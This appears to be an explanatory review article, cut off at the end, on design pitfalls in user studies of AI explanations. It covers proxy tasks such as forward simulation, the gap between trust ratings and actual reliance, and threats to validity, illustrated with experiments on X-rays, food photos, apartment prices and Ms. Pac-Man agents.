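# Study design pitfalls in measuring how people use AI explanations

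## What studies of AI explanations try to measure

Many AI systems give an explanation along with an answer, such as a heatmap laid over an image, a list of similar past cases, or a paragraph of reasons. Here, "explanation" means anything shown with an AI's answer to tell the user why the system gave it. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops and tests explanations. Its main practical hope is that explanations will help people judge when to accept the AI's answer and when to reject it. Researchers have run hundreds of user studies on explanations, but they measure such different things that two teams can both report that explanations "work" and mean unrelated things by it.

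A clinician reads a chest X-ray with the help of an AI system, which returns the diagnosis "pneumonia" and colours a patch of the lower left lung, the part of the image that weighed most in its output. The clinician looks at the patch, agrees, and prescribes antibiotics. The clinician may say afterwards that the colouring helped, but that is only evidence of the clinician's opinion. The clinician might have agreed with the diagnosis without the colouring, or the patch might have made a wrong diagnosis look well founded. To find out whether the colouring helps, a study would have to compare clinicians who see the diagnosis with the colouring and clinicians who see the same diagnosis without it. The scans would need confirmed diagnoses, and the AI would have to be wrong on a fair number of them. If the colouring helps, the clinicians who see it should reject more of the wrong diagnoses without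 rejecting more of the right ones.

This is also becoming a legal matter in the European Union, where Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, meaning that people check a system's outputs and can reject, correct or escalate them. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee these systems "effectively". Providers must enable the overseers to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output) and override the output. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what may help, and it sets no test of whether they do. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring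 and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards are late.

### Forms of explanation

The coloured patch on the X-ray is a feature attribution, a set of scores indicating how much each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a blood value) contributed to the output. Some attribution methods hide or alter parts of the input and record how the output changes, while others trace the output back through the network's internal weights. On an image, the scores form a heatmap, which shows where the system found its evidence but not what it found there. A patch over the lower lung could reflect pneumonia, an old scar, or a marker that one hospital's scanner prints in that corner.

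A system can also explain by example, showing past X-rays it treats as similar to the new one, with their confirmed diagnoses. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the system would have answered "bronchitis" if the white-cell count had been normal. Language models also produce explanations in prose. A written rationale gives reasons for the answer. Reasoning text is the step-by-step text the model writes before its answer, and users often read it as a record of how the model reached that answer.

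*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) lists further kinds of explanation, including data attribution, which traces an output to the training examples behind it, and analyses of a model's internal computations. These are usually meant for developers or researchers, and studies of people making decisions rarely use them.

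Any of these forms can misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Prose is especially risky because a rationale can cite all the right medical signs even when something else produced the diagnosis. Researchers can test faithfulness without users, but even a perfectly faithful heatmap may not help the clinician, and they need a study with people to find out whether it does.

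### Trust, understanding, reliance and decision quality

User studies mostly measure one or more of four things, and much confusion comes from treating a result about one as a result about another.

Trust is an attitude. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, describes it as a mix of confidence in the model's accuracy, comfort in using it, and willingness to let it decide. Researchers usually measure trust by self-report, meaning what participants say about their own trust, understanding or reasons. Understanding is a grasp of how the model works. Researchers can measure it by self-report ("I understand how the system decides") or test it, for instance by forward simulation, in which people predict what the AI will output. The survey found that explanations raised people's own sense of understanding but had mixed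 effects on tested understanding.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI's answer. Its two errors are overreliance (accepting a wrong answer) and underreliance (rejecting a correct one). Reliance can differ from trust. A tired clinician, for example, may rely heavily on a system they would rate as untrustworthy on a questionnaire. The literature does not always separate the two concepts. Rong and colleagues classify both trust questionnaires and the rate at which people agree with the AI as measures of trust. Agreement is an ambiguous measure even of reliance, because a clinician who reaches the same diagnosis unaided also counts as agreeing.

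Patients care about the quality of the final decision, which studies usually score as accuracy, sometimes together with the time taken. Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, describes the findings on decision quality as inconsistent, with some studies reporting that explanations improve decisions and others finding negligible or even negative effects. Accuracy also depends on the base rate of error, the share of cases in which the AI is wrong. If the AI is right on 90 scans out of 100, a clinician who accepts every diagnosis scores 90% without catching any errors, so high accuracy doesn't show that the clinician is overseeing the AI. Oversight requires discrimination, the ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which can be scored with several competing formulas.

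It would be easier to connect the four if the same studies measured several of them. Often they do not. In the overview that Rong and colleagues give of their 97 papers, 31 appear under trust and 20 under the joint performance of human and AI, but only six appear under both. Most of the evidence on whether explanations raise trust therefore comes from papers that could not show whether the extra trust led to better decisions. (The survey's remaining category, usability, takes in workload, satisfaction and ease of use, which are further still from the decision.)

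### Three kinds of validity

Whether a study supports its conclusion depends on three kinds of validity, whose names the field takes from psychology and the social sciences.

A measure has construct validity when it measures what it is named for. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that many evaluations came down to questions like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" A yes shows that the participant thinks so, but not that they could explain anything. According to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), very few studies in human-computer interaction evaluate whether a question measures the property it is supposed to. As a partial remedy, Van der Waa and colleagues, whose recommendations *WebXAII* (2025) summarises, advise researchers to define the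 purpose of an explanation as a construct before collecting data, along with its expected relation to the other constructs, so that the experiment has a hypothesis to test.

Internal validity concerns whether the explanation caused the measured difference. Suppose one group of clinicians sees an AI diagnosis with a heatmap and the other works with no AI at all. If the first group does better, the diagnosis alone could be the reason. A proper control condition (a group or set of trials without the feature under test) would keep the diagnosis and remove only the heatmap. Even that comparison may be too weak when the outcome is a rating. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation will make users more satisfied than none, unless it is obviously false. Some researchers therefore add a placebo explanation, which looks real but contains no relevant information.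 The design of a comparison can also favour the new method. Suh and colleagues found studies that compared it with a rival explanation containing grammatical errors or logical flaws.

External validity is whether a study's result would hold in real use. A heatmap that helps students sort X-rays in a quiet laboratory may not help a radiologist on a night shift. Most studies recruit non-experts, according to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), and many recruit crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay and may interact with a system less, and more quickly, than its real users would. One practical reason is that experts such as radiologists are expensive and busy, so a study that requires them may have only a few participants.

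### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers judged explanations largely by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". To replace that standard, they proposed three levels of evidence. This is now the field's best-known evaluation scheme, and it reflects the tension between realism and cost.

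The top level of Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task. For example, they say the best test of a system that helps doctors diagnose a disease is to have doctors make diagnoses with it. Studies at this level measure the outcome of the task, such as whether people identify errors better. A study that shows radiologists real scans but collects only their ratings of the heatmap doesn't qualify, because it doesn't measure how well they diagnose. Doshi-Velez and Kim also call for a baseline that is easy to forget, which is how much an explanation written by a human would have helped.

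Human-grounded evaluation gives real people a proxy task, a simplified task that stands in for the decision the explanation is meant to support. This allows larger samples of lay participants at lower cost. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and scores explanations by a formal property, such as how few features they mention.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought formal scores were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or explanation being scored. They also listed as open problems which formal scores suit which applications, and which features of a real task a simplified one has to keep. Most later research has gone ahead without answers to these questions. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56%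 claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. According to *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024), user studies became the field's gold standard without clear guidelines, and researchers reused questionable protocols and produced findings that are hard to compare.

### How much evidence there is

Suh and colleagues worked with a professional librarian to search titles and abstracts in Scopus, a research database, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI from about a decade. Only 253 of them also contained terms that suggested testing with people. The team read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 reported some form of human study. That is 54% of the 237 on-topic papers they read and 0.7% of all the papers in the search. Some of the rest argued that their method was explainable by design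 and so needed no test. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30 or 40%.

The figure of 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The published search pairs words like "human" and "user" with "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but not with "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study". The 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues report amounts to about 68 papers from three conferences in two years, so 128 from the entire literature in ten years seems too few. An earlier review of 300 papers by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh's team cites, found that one in five tested with users. Suh and colleagues allow for error in their search and point out that even a tenfold correction would raise the share only to 7%. By any of these counts, papers that test explanations on people are a minority, and probably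 a small one.

Those that do are often small and report little about who took part. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies, of which 81 had fewer than 100 participants. Only 34 reported what the participants knew about AI, and 57 reported what they knew about the subject matter. With 50 people in each of two groups, a study using the usual statistical thresholds will reliably detect only a difference of more than about half a standard deviation. The effect of adding a heatmap to a diagnosis that the clinician can already see may well be smaller than that. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts.

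More participants would not fix flaws in study design. In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers that included user studies, the largest such collection among these reviews. They conclude that most of the studies fall short on reproducibility, discussion of their own limitations, and comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations. Most also use participants and settings that differ greatly from those for which the explanations are intended.

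## Tasks that stand in for real decisions

The most basic way a study can differ from real use is by asking its participants a different question. A clinician with a heatmap has to decide whether the patient has pneumonia, while a study participant may only have to guess the AI's output or pick the better of two heatmaps. According to *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), a framework for describing who uses explanations and what for, the most common evaluations with people used a proxy task, stand-ins for the real users such as crowd workers, or both. Studies with realistic users and decisions were rare.

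Researchers use proxy tasks partly because lay participants are cheaper than radiologists. Proxy tasks also give researchers more control. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a researcher who wants to know which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. With an abstract task, the researcher can set the time limit and hold the difficulty constant, which is hard to do on a hospital ward. Finally, proxy tasks have known right answers. Researchers can score guesses about an AI's output immediately because they already have the output, whereas the true diagnosis behind a scan may take weeks to emerge.

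Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested three tasks of this kind. In a forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they get an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would alter it. Forward simulation has become a standard test of understanding, on the reasoning that someone who knows why a model gives its answers should be able to predict the next one.

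### How forward simulation works

The details of a forward simulation test matter a good deal, because people can predict a model well for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a version that closes off several of these routes. Their participants first studied 16 inputs, for example excerpts from film reviews, along with the correct label and the model's output for each. They then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. Next they went back to the original 16, which now came with explanations, and finally they predicted the same new inputs again. The gain from one round of predictions to the next is the estimated effect of the explanations. (A second look at the same material could also help, and no group repeated the steps without explanations.)

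Participants never saw explanations for the inputs they had to predict, because an explanation can reveal the answer. For example, LIME, a popular method that estimates each feature's weight by fitting a simple model around a single input, also displays the probability of the predicted answer. Three earlier studies had used the same items for explanation and prediction.

Hase and Bansal also chose test items so that the model was wrong on half of them. Their film-review model was right about 81% of the time. On an ordinary sample, a participant who could tell a positive review from a negative one would have predicted the model's answers about that often without knowing how it worked.

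Under these conditions, the study found clear effects for only two of five explanation methods, based on 2,166 responses from 32 students. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points when the model predicted income from a table of personal records. A method that shows a similar known case raised it by about 10 points in counterfactual simulation. The margins of error were roughly 10 points either way, so the study could easily have missed small effects from the other methods.

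### The same explanations in a proxy task and a decision

Researchers can check a proxy task by running it alongside the decision it replaces. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments that did this, both using the same 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time.

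Participants saw two kinds of explanation, each for half of the session. The example-based explanations showed four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar, and the ingredient lists named the main ingredients it had recognised. Either kind could reveal a mistake. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and in another it listed avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

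In the first experiment, 183 crowd workers did the proxy task. They saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 crowd workers judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with explanations, 19 saw the answer alone, and 18 had no AI.

| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
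| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Both the trust ratings and people's preferences reversed from one task to the other. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants in the proxy task which AI they would rather use if they had to judge the fat content of food, and 62% chose the one with examples. Of the participants who actually judged fat content, 63% preferred the one with ingredient lists.

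Accuracy in the proxy task was no better a guide. When people made the real decision and the AI was wrong, those who saw examples gave the right answer far more often. Proxy accuracy was the same for both formats, which would have suggested that the choice between them didn't matter. The proxy task's trust ratings did favour examples, but that may have been luck, since people making the real decision trusted examples less even though they caught more errors with them.

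Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. In the proxy task, people cannot predict the AI's answer without studying the explanation. Participants preferred examples there because they found ingredient lists more mentally demanding. In the decision task, people can accept the AI's on-screen answer without working through the explanation. The researchers suspect that many participants did this with the ingredient lists, and that the lists may have made the AI look more competent because they seemed to need more thought. This account fits their small think-aloud study, in which participants had to talk through the decision and then mostly preferred examples.

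The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. Participants rated mental demand only in the proxy task, and nobody measured how closely people read the lists when deciding. The tasks also differed in ways other than how much attention people paid. The proxy task revealed the true fat content, which the decision task had to hide, and the explanations in the decision task included the AI's answer.

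The findings are also limited because the participants were crowd workers doing a short task on one subject, with a simulated AI and nothing at stake. Even the "actual" decision was therefore a stand-in for a more serious one. The differences in trust were small, at 0.15 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The comparisons with the baseline groups are weaker. People with explanations were right on 74% of plates, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's answer, but the lower figure comes from only 19 people. Anyone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 75%. The 18 people without an AI scored 46% on a yes-or-no question, which is close to chance, so participants had little knowledge of their own to judge the AI's answers with, and less than a dietitian would have had.

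*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), a larger series of experiments, found a similar gap when the same people did both tasks. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and only some participants saw its formula. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. They did not follow those predictions any more closely, although doing so would have made them more accurate. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced two unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

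Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload caused this result, and that people busy with the formula may have missed what was strange about the apartment. When a later experiment added a note pointing out the unusual features, the difference almost disappeared. Forced attention cannot fully explain the result, because everyone had to predict the model's output before estimating each price. Being able to predict the model's output seems to have helped people little in noticing that it would get this apartment wrong.

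### How faithful does an explanation need to be?

Even if forward simulation is a poor guide to decisions, it may be a good way to study an earlier step, how an explanation affects the user's understanding of the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to test whether more faithful explanations make a model easier to predict. Developers routinely treat a higher faithfulness score as an improvement, but earlier experiments had mostly compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones.

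Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and showed them wavy lines, each made up of 200 points. Each line had a peak or valley added to one stretch of 30 points. A simulated AI labelled the line "Class A" for a peak and "Class B" for a valley. The rest of the line had random bumps of about the same size, so people needed a heatmap highlighting the stretch to know where to look. The researchers shifted the heatmap sideways to vary how much of the stretch it covered. It covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and each participant saw only one of these levels. Participants practised on 20 lines, with feedback on what the AI had decided, and then predicted its label for 20 more without feedback.

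| Heatmap correctness | Mean accuracy (guessing = 50%) | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the true difference could have been zero or as much as 15 points. Between 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues found no further drop and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They interpret the pattern as a threshold below which a heatmap stops being useful and further errors make no difference.

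That interpretation needs some care because accuracy had hardly any room left to fall. At 70%, people were only about four points above guessing, and another 10-point drop would have put them well below chance. The decline might have continued in an easier task where people still did fairly well with a 70% heatmap. The study also had no group without a heatmap, so it cannot show whether a poor heatmap is merely useless or draws people's eyes to the wrong place.

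The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, but many of the others did little better than guess, so a faithful explanation was evidently not enough for them. When asked what the AI was looking for, some people described only the coloured area and not the line underneath.

Of the 23 who predicted well, only 12 named the peaks and valleys when asked how the AI told the classes apart. Nine described some other pattern and two gave none. These 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words, which is plausible because the lines were abstract. Or they may have learned a habit that worked on these lines without knowing the AI's rule. An overseer who relies on such a habit could make wrong predictions when the cases change. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark that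 tests how well explanations help to predict the behaviour of language models, addresses this problem by using test questions that differ systematically from the ones used for learning. If the questions were similar, a predictor could interpolate between known answers.

Participants also rated the explanations, on statements such as whether they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct heatmaps, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict the AI somewhat better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. At the other levels of correctness, the correlations were mostly near zero. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% of people agreed that they understood the AI, though on average they could barely predict it. These results were exploratory, with about 50 people per group, so the figures are uncertain. If the pattern holds, though, ratings are hard to interpret outside an artificial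 task like this one, because researchers seldom know how correct an explanation is and so cannot tell whether high ratings reflect an ability to predict the AI.

The simulated AI in this study never made a mistake, so anyone who worked out how to classify the lines could also predict the AI, and the study could not separate the two abilities. Baer and colleagues propose varying the AI's accuracy and the explanation's correctness separately, which would show whether people notice when a faithful explanation reveals bad reasoning.

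### When a proxy task is the right choice

Baer and colleagues accept that success in forward simulation may not carry over to decisions, but they defend the test as a "minimal requirement". They argue that if an explanation cannot help people predict what an AI will do even in a controlled setting, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice.

An explanation format that doesn't help people predict an AI's answers could presumably still help them check those answers. A clinician who can see the AI's diagnosis doesn't need to predict it, and only needs a reason to doubt it when it is wrong. An explanation can provide that reason without teaching the clinician anything general about the model. For example, if an AI explains its answer about a plate of churros by showing a photograph of fries, the photograph is enough to show that something has gone wrong with that answer. Buçinca's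 two formats were equally good for predicting the AI, but one was better for catching its errors.

The argument is stronger where predicting the model is part of the overseer's job. Before a hospital lets an AI read some scans without review, somebody has to judge how it will behave on new scans. Forward simulation tests that ability almost directly. Other oversight jobs also involve questions about the model itself. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank employee who must find out whether an AI used an illegal attribute, such as gender, in a loan recommendation. The employee can't answer that by looking at the applicant's finances. A study that asks participants to spot forbidden features is a simplified version of this job, and its participants need the explanation as much as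 the employee does.

Nofshin and colleagues chose tasks that people could not do without an explanation, so that any difference in performance would come from the explanation's content. They found that people needed faithful explanations to detect forbidden features and to predict outputs. For "what if" questions, it mattered more that explanations were consistent across similar inputs. Controlled tasks are well suited to showing which information people need for a given question, but they can't show whether a busy loan officer would read it.

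Even among proxy tasks, the best type of explanation depends on the task. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) gave crowd workers two tasks, with 20 people for each type of explanation. In one task, participants judged whether raising a feature would raise the model's output. They were right 69% of the time with LIME, 49% with no explanation, and 41% with SHAP, another method that scores the importance of each feature. In the other task, participants had to detect whether someone had filled gaps in the training data with an average value. They were right 67% of the time with SHAP and 48% with LIME. A researcher who used only one of these tasks would have recommended a method that was little use for the other.

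Chen and colleagues also offer a way to screen explanations before recruiting participants. They train a separate machine-learning model on exactly the information that participants would see, and test whether it can answer the study's question. On the "what if" task, this model reached almost 100% accuracy with LIME but only 65% with SHAP. If a model trained on a thousand examples cannot find the answer in an explanation, people probably won't either. But people may still fail where the model succeeds, because they can get bored or skip the explanation. Crowd workers with LIME were wrong on nearly a third of the questions.

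The choice of a proxy task should start from what the real user needs to find out. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investment experience about what makes an explanation good for different purposes. For auditing a model, respondents put faithfulness first and also wanted completeness, meaning that the explanation covers everything the model used. For help with decisions, completeness mattered much less, and respondents gave the highest rating to showing how certain the AI was. Forward simulation does not measure whether an explanation shows this. Liao and colleagues suggest a different proxy for decision support, in which people judge from the explanation whether the AI's answer is uncertain. The survey only collected opinions from small groups, and the food experiments show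 that people's preferences can change once they do the task. But the suggested proxy is closer than forward simulation to what a clinician with a doubtful diagnosis has to do.

### A test for proxy tasks

A proxy task can reasonably replace a decision if it meets four conditions.

Participants should have the same information as the real user. If a clinician sees the AI's diagnosis next to the heatmap, participants should see it too, and they should not get facts the clinician would lack. In forward simulation, participants predict the AI's answer, so the study has to hide it. Forward simulation therefore never meets this condition when it stands in for checking the AI's answers. It can meet the condition when it stands in for deciding in advance where to use an AI.

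Participants should also be as free to ignore the explanation as real users are. A clinician can accept a diagnosis without looking at the heatmap, and on a busy shift has good reason to. If participants cannot finish the task without studying the explanation, the experiment measures what people can get out of it when they have to use it. This is less of a problem for the bank employee, whose job requires reading the explanation.

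The AI should make the same kinds of errors in the study as it does in real use. Anyone can see the error if an AI mistakes churros for fries. But if it mistakes an old lung scar for pneumonia, a heatmap over that patch of lung won't reveal the error to a lay participant, and perhaps not to a radiologist either. The error rate matters too, because people who know that the AI is wrong on a quarter or half of the items may check each answer more carefully than if it failed once in a hundred cases.

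Finally, there should be evidence that the explanations that do best in the proxy task also do best in the real one, though the scores need not match. Rong and colleagues recommend proxy tasks that resemble real ones, are simple to implement, build on existing work, and draw on a little background knowledge but not too much. They add that researchers have rarely made the link to real applications explicit, and they call for proxies with a verified connection to actual tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim had imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and measured performance in every cell. Filling it would be very expensive, because each cell needs a study in a real application. To check a single proxy, a researcher needs only one row, but it should include more than two explanations, because a worthless proxy would put two in the right order about half the time.

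## Ratings of trust and helpfulness compared with behaviour

Rating scales are the easiest way to evaluate an explanation. After a few minutes with a system, participants mark how far they agree with statements such as "I trust this AI". The researcher doesn't need confirmed diagnoses or an AI that is wrong on a known share of cases. But the ratings may not match behaviour. In the experiment with heatmaps on wavy lines, more than a third of the people shown poor heatmaps agreed that they understood the AI, though they could barely predict its answers.

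### What the scales ask

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a common questionnaire from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) still used it, with participants rating eight statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements cover whether the explanation is satisfactory, detailed and complete, and whether it shows how accurate the model is. The last one is that the explanations "allow me to judge when I should and should not trust it". Human oversight needs this ability, but the scale measures only whether people believe they have it, so someone who has just accepted every wrong answer can still strongly agree.

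Trust scales vary more. Hoffman and colleagues describe one with only two questions, whether the user trusts the system and whether they are prepared to rely on it. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a longer one in German, with six statements about trust and five about distrust. *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations on very small devices, measured perceived understanding by averaging people's agreement with statements such as "I can predict how the AI model will behave". Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, would have tested that ability directly.

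All these scales are reasonable measures of how people experience a system, such as whether clinicians find a heatmap acceptable, whether they would be willing to use it, and how much effort it seems to take. Behaviour is a poor substitute for these ratings. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators handled several simulated flight tasks at once with optional automation. The aviators performed better the more they used the automation, but they did not rate their workload as any lower, which the performance scores alone could not have shown.

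### Why a rating and a decision can differ

Fluent text can feel informative even when it doesn't help people judge an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates eight science and mathematics problems each, from an Indian engineering entrance exam that was mostly too hard for them. A language model had solved half of the problems correctly. Participants judged whether each of the model's answers was right and received a small payment for each correct judgement. Those who saw an explanation also rated whether it helped them understand how the model had reached its answer.

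| Shown with the answer | Rated helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60% | 54% |
| Rationale arguing for the answer | 83% | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 72% | 68% | 47% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 64% | 66% | 51% |
| Full reasoning text | 57% | 75% | 54% |

People rated the one-sided rationale most helpful and also accepted the most wrong answers with it. Each group of 25 judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could easily be chance. The differences in ratings are much larger, and nothing in the behaviour matches the one-sided rationale's lead there.

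The rates that Palod and colleagues report imply that people who found the full reasoning text helpful accepted about 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. Those who found it unhelpful accepted about 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. The rating came after the judgement, so some people may have called the text helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right. In that case, "helpful" would still mostly mean that they had agreed with the answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern without relying on ratings. Explanations made people follow the AI more, but their decisions were no more accurate on average.

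People also misjudge their own performance. Most people, for example, think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how a language model would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain that could be due to chance. In some cases, a participant dropped a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation.

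The questionnaire also asks about a general attitude, whereas oversight consists of single decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something people decide case by case. A clinician can trust an AI in general and still reject its reading of one scan because the coloured patch marks an old scar. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) also found that people in a simulated warehouse task used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. A clinician with modest trust in the AI may therefore follow it on scans they find hard to read.

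Patton also collected correlations between trust ratings and the use of automation from earlier experiments. The average was 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in use. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though some came from as few as six people. Patton and Wickens (2024) add in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, the published version of this review, that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. Ranes and colleagues found that neither of their two trust questionnaires predicted when the aviators used the automation, though with 17 people they could have missed a moderate link. These experiments mostly concern alarms, vehicles and other automation without explanations, so the figures may not carry over exactly to AI with explanations.

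Finally, participants can guess what the researcher hopes to find. If a study shows people a new heatmap and then asks whether it helped, they can tell that "yes" is the polite answer. The wording of the questions can also inflate ratings. All eight statements on the satisfaction scale favour the explanation, so anyone who tends to agree with statements will give it a high score. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) lists bias and misread questions among the reasons for measuring reliance instead. Participants who want to please can also accept more of the AI's answers, but they cannot catch errors they haven't noticed. Measuring how much these guesses affect ratings is hard because it would take an experiment that told different groups different things about the hoped-for result.

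### Identifying the goal of a game-playing agent

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared ratings with performance for four kinds of explanation. They trained four AI agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man. One was rewarded for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, a third for staying alive, and the fourth for losing a life quickly. The task was to identify an agent's goal, as a developer has to when debugging a trained agent.

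For each question, the 100 participants, recruited online, saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and chose which of the four goals the agent had, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They answered four questions for each kind of explanation and rated their confidence in each answer. After each set of four, they rated their overall confidence, how easy the task had been, and how well the explanation had helped them understand the goal.

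| Explanation | Correct | Confidence (1 to 5) | Ease (1 to 5) | Understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heatmap | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The ratings did pick out the best explanation. They were no use for much else. People felt they understood the goal almost as well from the sentence as from the video, but with the sentence they did little better than guess. They gave the lowest ratings to the reward chart, which came second in accuracy. (Most of the chart's advantage came from the agent that was trying to lose, the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign.)

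Confidence in individual answers was just as uneven. With the video, people were right 31% of the time when they felt unconfident and 60% when they felt very confident. With the sentence, they felt confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers but got only about 28% of those right, so an overseer in that position could not use their own confidence to detect errors.

Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reports cannot establish whether an explanation works. Noise may account for part of the weak link between individual people's ratings and their accuracy. With four questions per explanation, one lucky guess raises a person's score by 25 points, which would weaken any correlation. Some participants also said they found the survey or the explanations confusing, and the study did not check whether they kept paying attention. These problems do not explain why people felt they understood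 the sentence about as well as the video, because each of those averages comes from 100 people's ratings.

### Trusting more and following less

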